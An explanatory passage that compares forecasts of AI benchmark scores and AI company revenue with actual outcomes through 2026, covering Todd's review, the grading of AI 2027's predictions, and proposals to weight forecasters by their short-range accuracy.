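Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts against events up to October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. The following table compares some of these forecasts with the 2025 AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analyzed, whose 421 respondents mostly expected fast progress. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems,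 Cybench tests cybersecurity, and SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench Pro test programming.

| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
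| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd names two mistakes that help explain the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters in 2021 also underestimated benchmark progress, but apparently for different reasons, since on PASCAL-Context they bet on no movement at all.

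The revenue figures also count against the idea that practical effects lag behind test scores. The survey's respondents forecast most benchmarks closely but underestimated revenue by a factor of almost two. The tournament could not have shown this, because its economic questions concerned share prices, GDP and industrial output. Todd agrees with most forecasters that large effects on GDP and employment had not yet appeared by late 2026.

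At least one forecast has overestimated the pace of AI progress during a period when nearly all others underestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that they had helped to write. They found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. However, the scenario described what its writers thought most likely, rather than a midpoint between faster and slower outcomes.

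Organizers and funders still want scores like these for deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust, too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, the horizons Metaculus scored in 2021, and using each forecaster's record to weight their longer-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a version of this on its 2022 participants. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks such as human extinction, so short-range accuracy gave little guidance on whose views of those risks to trust.
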